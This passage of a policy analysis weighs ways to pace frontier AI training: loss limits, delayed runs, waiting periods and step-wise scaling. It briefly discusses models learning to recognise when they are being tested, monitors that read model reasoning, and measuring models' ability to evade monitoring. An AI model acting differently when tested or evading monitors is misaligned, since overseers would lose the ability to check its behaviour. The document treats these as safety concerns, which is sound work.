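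Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. In the same passage, Pachocki expects further progress in pretraining to make models better at recognising when they are being tested, and to weaken the main methods developers use to check alignment. If built-up software gains were released suddenly, that loss of reliability would arrive in the same training run as the new capabilities.

### A common limit on loss

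Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of what companies would need first is a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the plan, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric to track and set limits on.

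A limit on loss would create a worse algorithmic overhang than a power shortage. Because it restricts the result rather than the hardware, it blocks all pretraining gains beyond the permitted level, including the scale-free ones that companies can use during a shortage. Companies could use the gains only to reach the same loss with less compute. If the limit were lifted after two years, effective compute could jump 81-fold, as in the worst case for a limit on run size.

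Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that companies would keep discovering methods they couldn't use under the limit. A company that broke the limit, or outlasted it, could then return to something close to the old trend very quickly. They also warn that stored methods can leak or be stolen. This danger applies equally to a power shortage, since a company waiting for electricity could lose its research to a rival that already has power. They still favour the proposal but would prefer it to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, which would require auditors to inspect work that companies guard closely.

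Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in limiting loss, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

1. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.
2. Companies could make the number worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

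Lorica also reports that Anthropic's reply said companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train models. That would create an algorithmic overhang under a rule instead of a power shortage.

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the second drawback with a model trained never to produce the letter "Z", which would have infinite loss on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so Anthropic would reach the same numerical limit sooner.

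Instead of a single limit, Kaplan wants companies to track capability after full training, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people care about. But a company can take them only on a model it has already trained, so after a sudden release of software gains they would detect a jump only after it happened. Loss is less meaningful, but companies can measure it earlier.

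### Delaying a run by six weeks

Anthropic gave a small example of a deliberate delay at the end of November 2026, when it announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The company postponed the run by at least six weeks to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (announcement quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

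Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the path to advanced AI, expect the delay to Anthropic's training run to have almost no effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median postponement of two to three days and thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods than it would have used in November. By this estimate, the company recovers more than 90% of the lost time.

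Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose six weeks of its lead while the date of dangerous capabilities hardly moves. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, not from an observed recovery. If it is right, a data centre that received its power six weeks late would also delay dangerous capabilities very little, as long as its owner's research continued elsewhere. A long shortage could delay them more because it also reduces experiments.

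Lifland expects more from a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a company doesn't use its new model to develop stronger ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that if companies kept to 14 days throughout AI's takeover of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Unlike a delayed run, a waiting period recurs with every model, so the delays add up. It also gives evaluators time with each new model before it speeds up research, when warning is most valuable after a release.

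### Raising run size in steps

The most direct way to avoid a sudden jump is to split it into several smaller ones. AI Impacts recommends that governments that limit training compute raise the limit gradually instead of letting it expire, or require audits of large training runs. A company coming out of a power shortage could also choose to scale up its training runs gradually, even if all its new capacity were available from the first day.

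In the example, it could train three models, each worth one doubling, and spend three weeks testing each of the first two before starting the next run. The first run needs a fifth of the final run's compute and takes 22 days, and the second takes 49 days.

| | One large run | Three runs with tests between them |
|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | Day 22, as a checkpoint | Day 22, as a finished model |
| 108 hours | Day 49, as a checkpoint | Day 92 |
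| 216 hours | Day 107 | Day 220 |
| Warning time | 85 days | 198 days |

Training in steps would more than double the warning time, bringing it close to the 7.2 months of the ordinary trend. It would take the company nearly four months longer and require two extra runs, which together use two thirds as much compute as the final one. If the company started each run without waiting for tests of the previous one, it would save six weeks and still have 156 days of warning, but it would have to be willing to stop a run already under way.

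Finished models are also better evidence than checkpoints, because a company can give each one full reinforcement learning and have outsiders test it. If the horizon rose more at the first step than the extra hardware and the small-run forecasts implied, the excess would measure how much stored software progress the larger runs were releasing, and the company would know this with two steps still to go.

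The steps would be less clean than they look in the table, because new capacity also speeds up experiments. In the earlier example, software improved 2.8 times as fast as usual just after the release. If that happened here, the third model would pass 216 hours, or reach it on a shorter schedule. A company would have to account for that progress when choosing the size of each step.

The delay is the main reason companies might refuse to scale in steps. Four months is longer than many American companies' lead over one another, so a company that scaled in steps on its own could lose its place to one that did not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore wants legislation that would bind every frontier developer, with testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies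 would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began to train a new frontier model. A company that went straight to its largest run would complete one assessment, while one that moved in steps would complete three, so the law would also have to limit step size to protect warning time. A rule in one country would still leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

A limit on how much larger each training run may be than the last would address the jump directly, and a company could use the rest of its capacity for customers in the meantime. Asking utilities to connect new sites in stages would be less targeted. Large campuses already open building by building, and the owner could still use all the buildings for one run once the last one had power.

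### Whether the extra time is worth having

A power shortage could help safety by delaying dangerous capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that companies have to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A shortage slows that growth without anyone having to agree to it. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained before it.

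The argument that a shortage harms safety depends on when time is most useful. AI Impacts argues that time is more useful close to dangerous capabilities, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they will face. If so, steady progress over two years would be better than two years of no progress followed by a jump to the same level. Safety researchers also need compute for experiments, and during a shortage they would compete for it with customers and the next training run.

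In the example, there are 3.6 months before the first sign and 7.2 after it if there is no shortage. If there is a shortage in which models stop improving, and tests are frequent during the run, there are about 12.7 months before the sign and 2.8 after it. By this rough comparison, the shortage is an improvement only if a month after the sign is worth less than about twice as much as a month before it. That threshold rises to nearly eight times if models keep improving at two fifths of the old pace, and to more than ten times if they stop improving but the company scales in steps afterwards.

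Reasonable estimates of the true ratio could fall above or below two. Before any sign appears, researchers can secure model weights and build monitoring tools, because neither task depends much on knowing which capability will come first. Defences against a particular capability, such as fixing the software that a new model could attack, mostly have to wait for the sign. Ratios of eight or ten are harder to justify, so a shortage probably helps as long as models keep improving visibly or companies scale up in steps.

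Lifland thinks that very low alignment risk requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short to provide them. If so, a few months gained or lost would matter little. An American power shortage would also use up part of that lead without slowing Chinese developers, and Lifland wants any slowdown to serve as a basis for negotiating with China.

How companies use the shortage also matters, and they have some control over that. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. A company short of power could do the same, since researchers without enough compute for large experiments lose less by changing projects. Fewer of its people would then be looking for methods that help only in larger runs, so the jump when new capacity arrives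 would be smaller.
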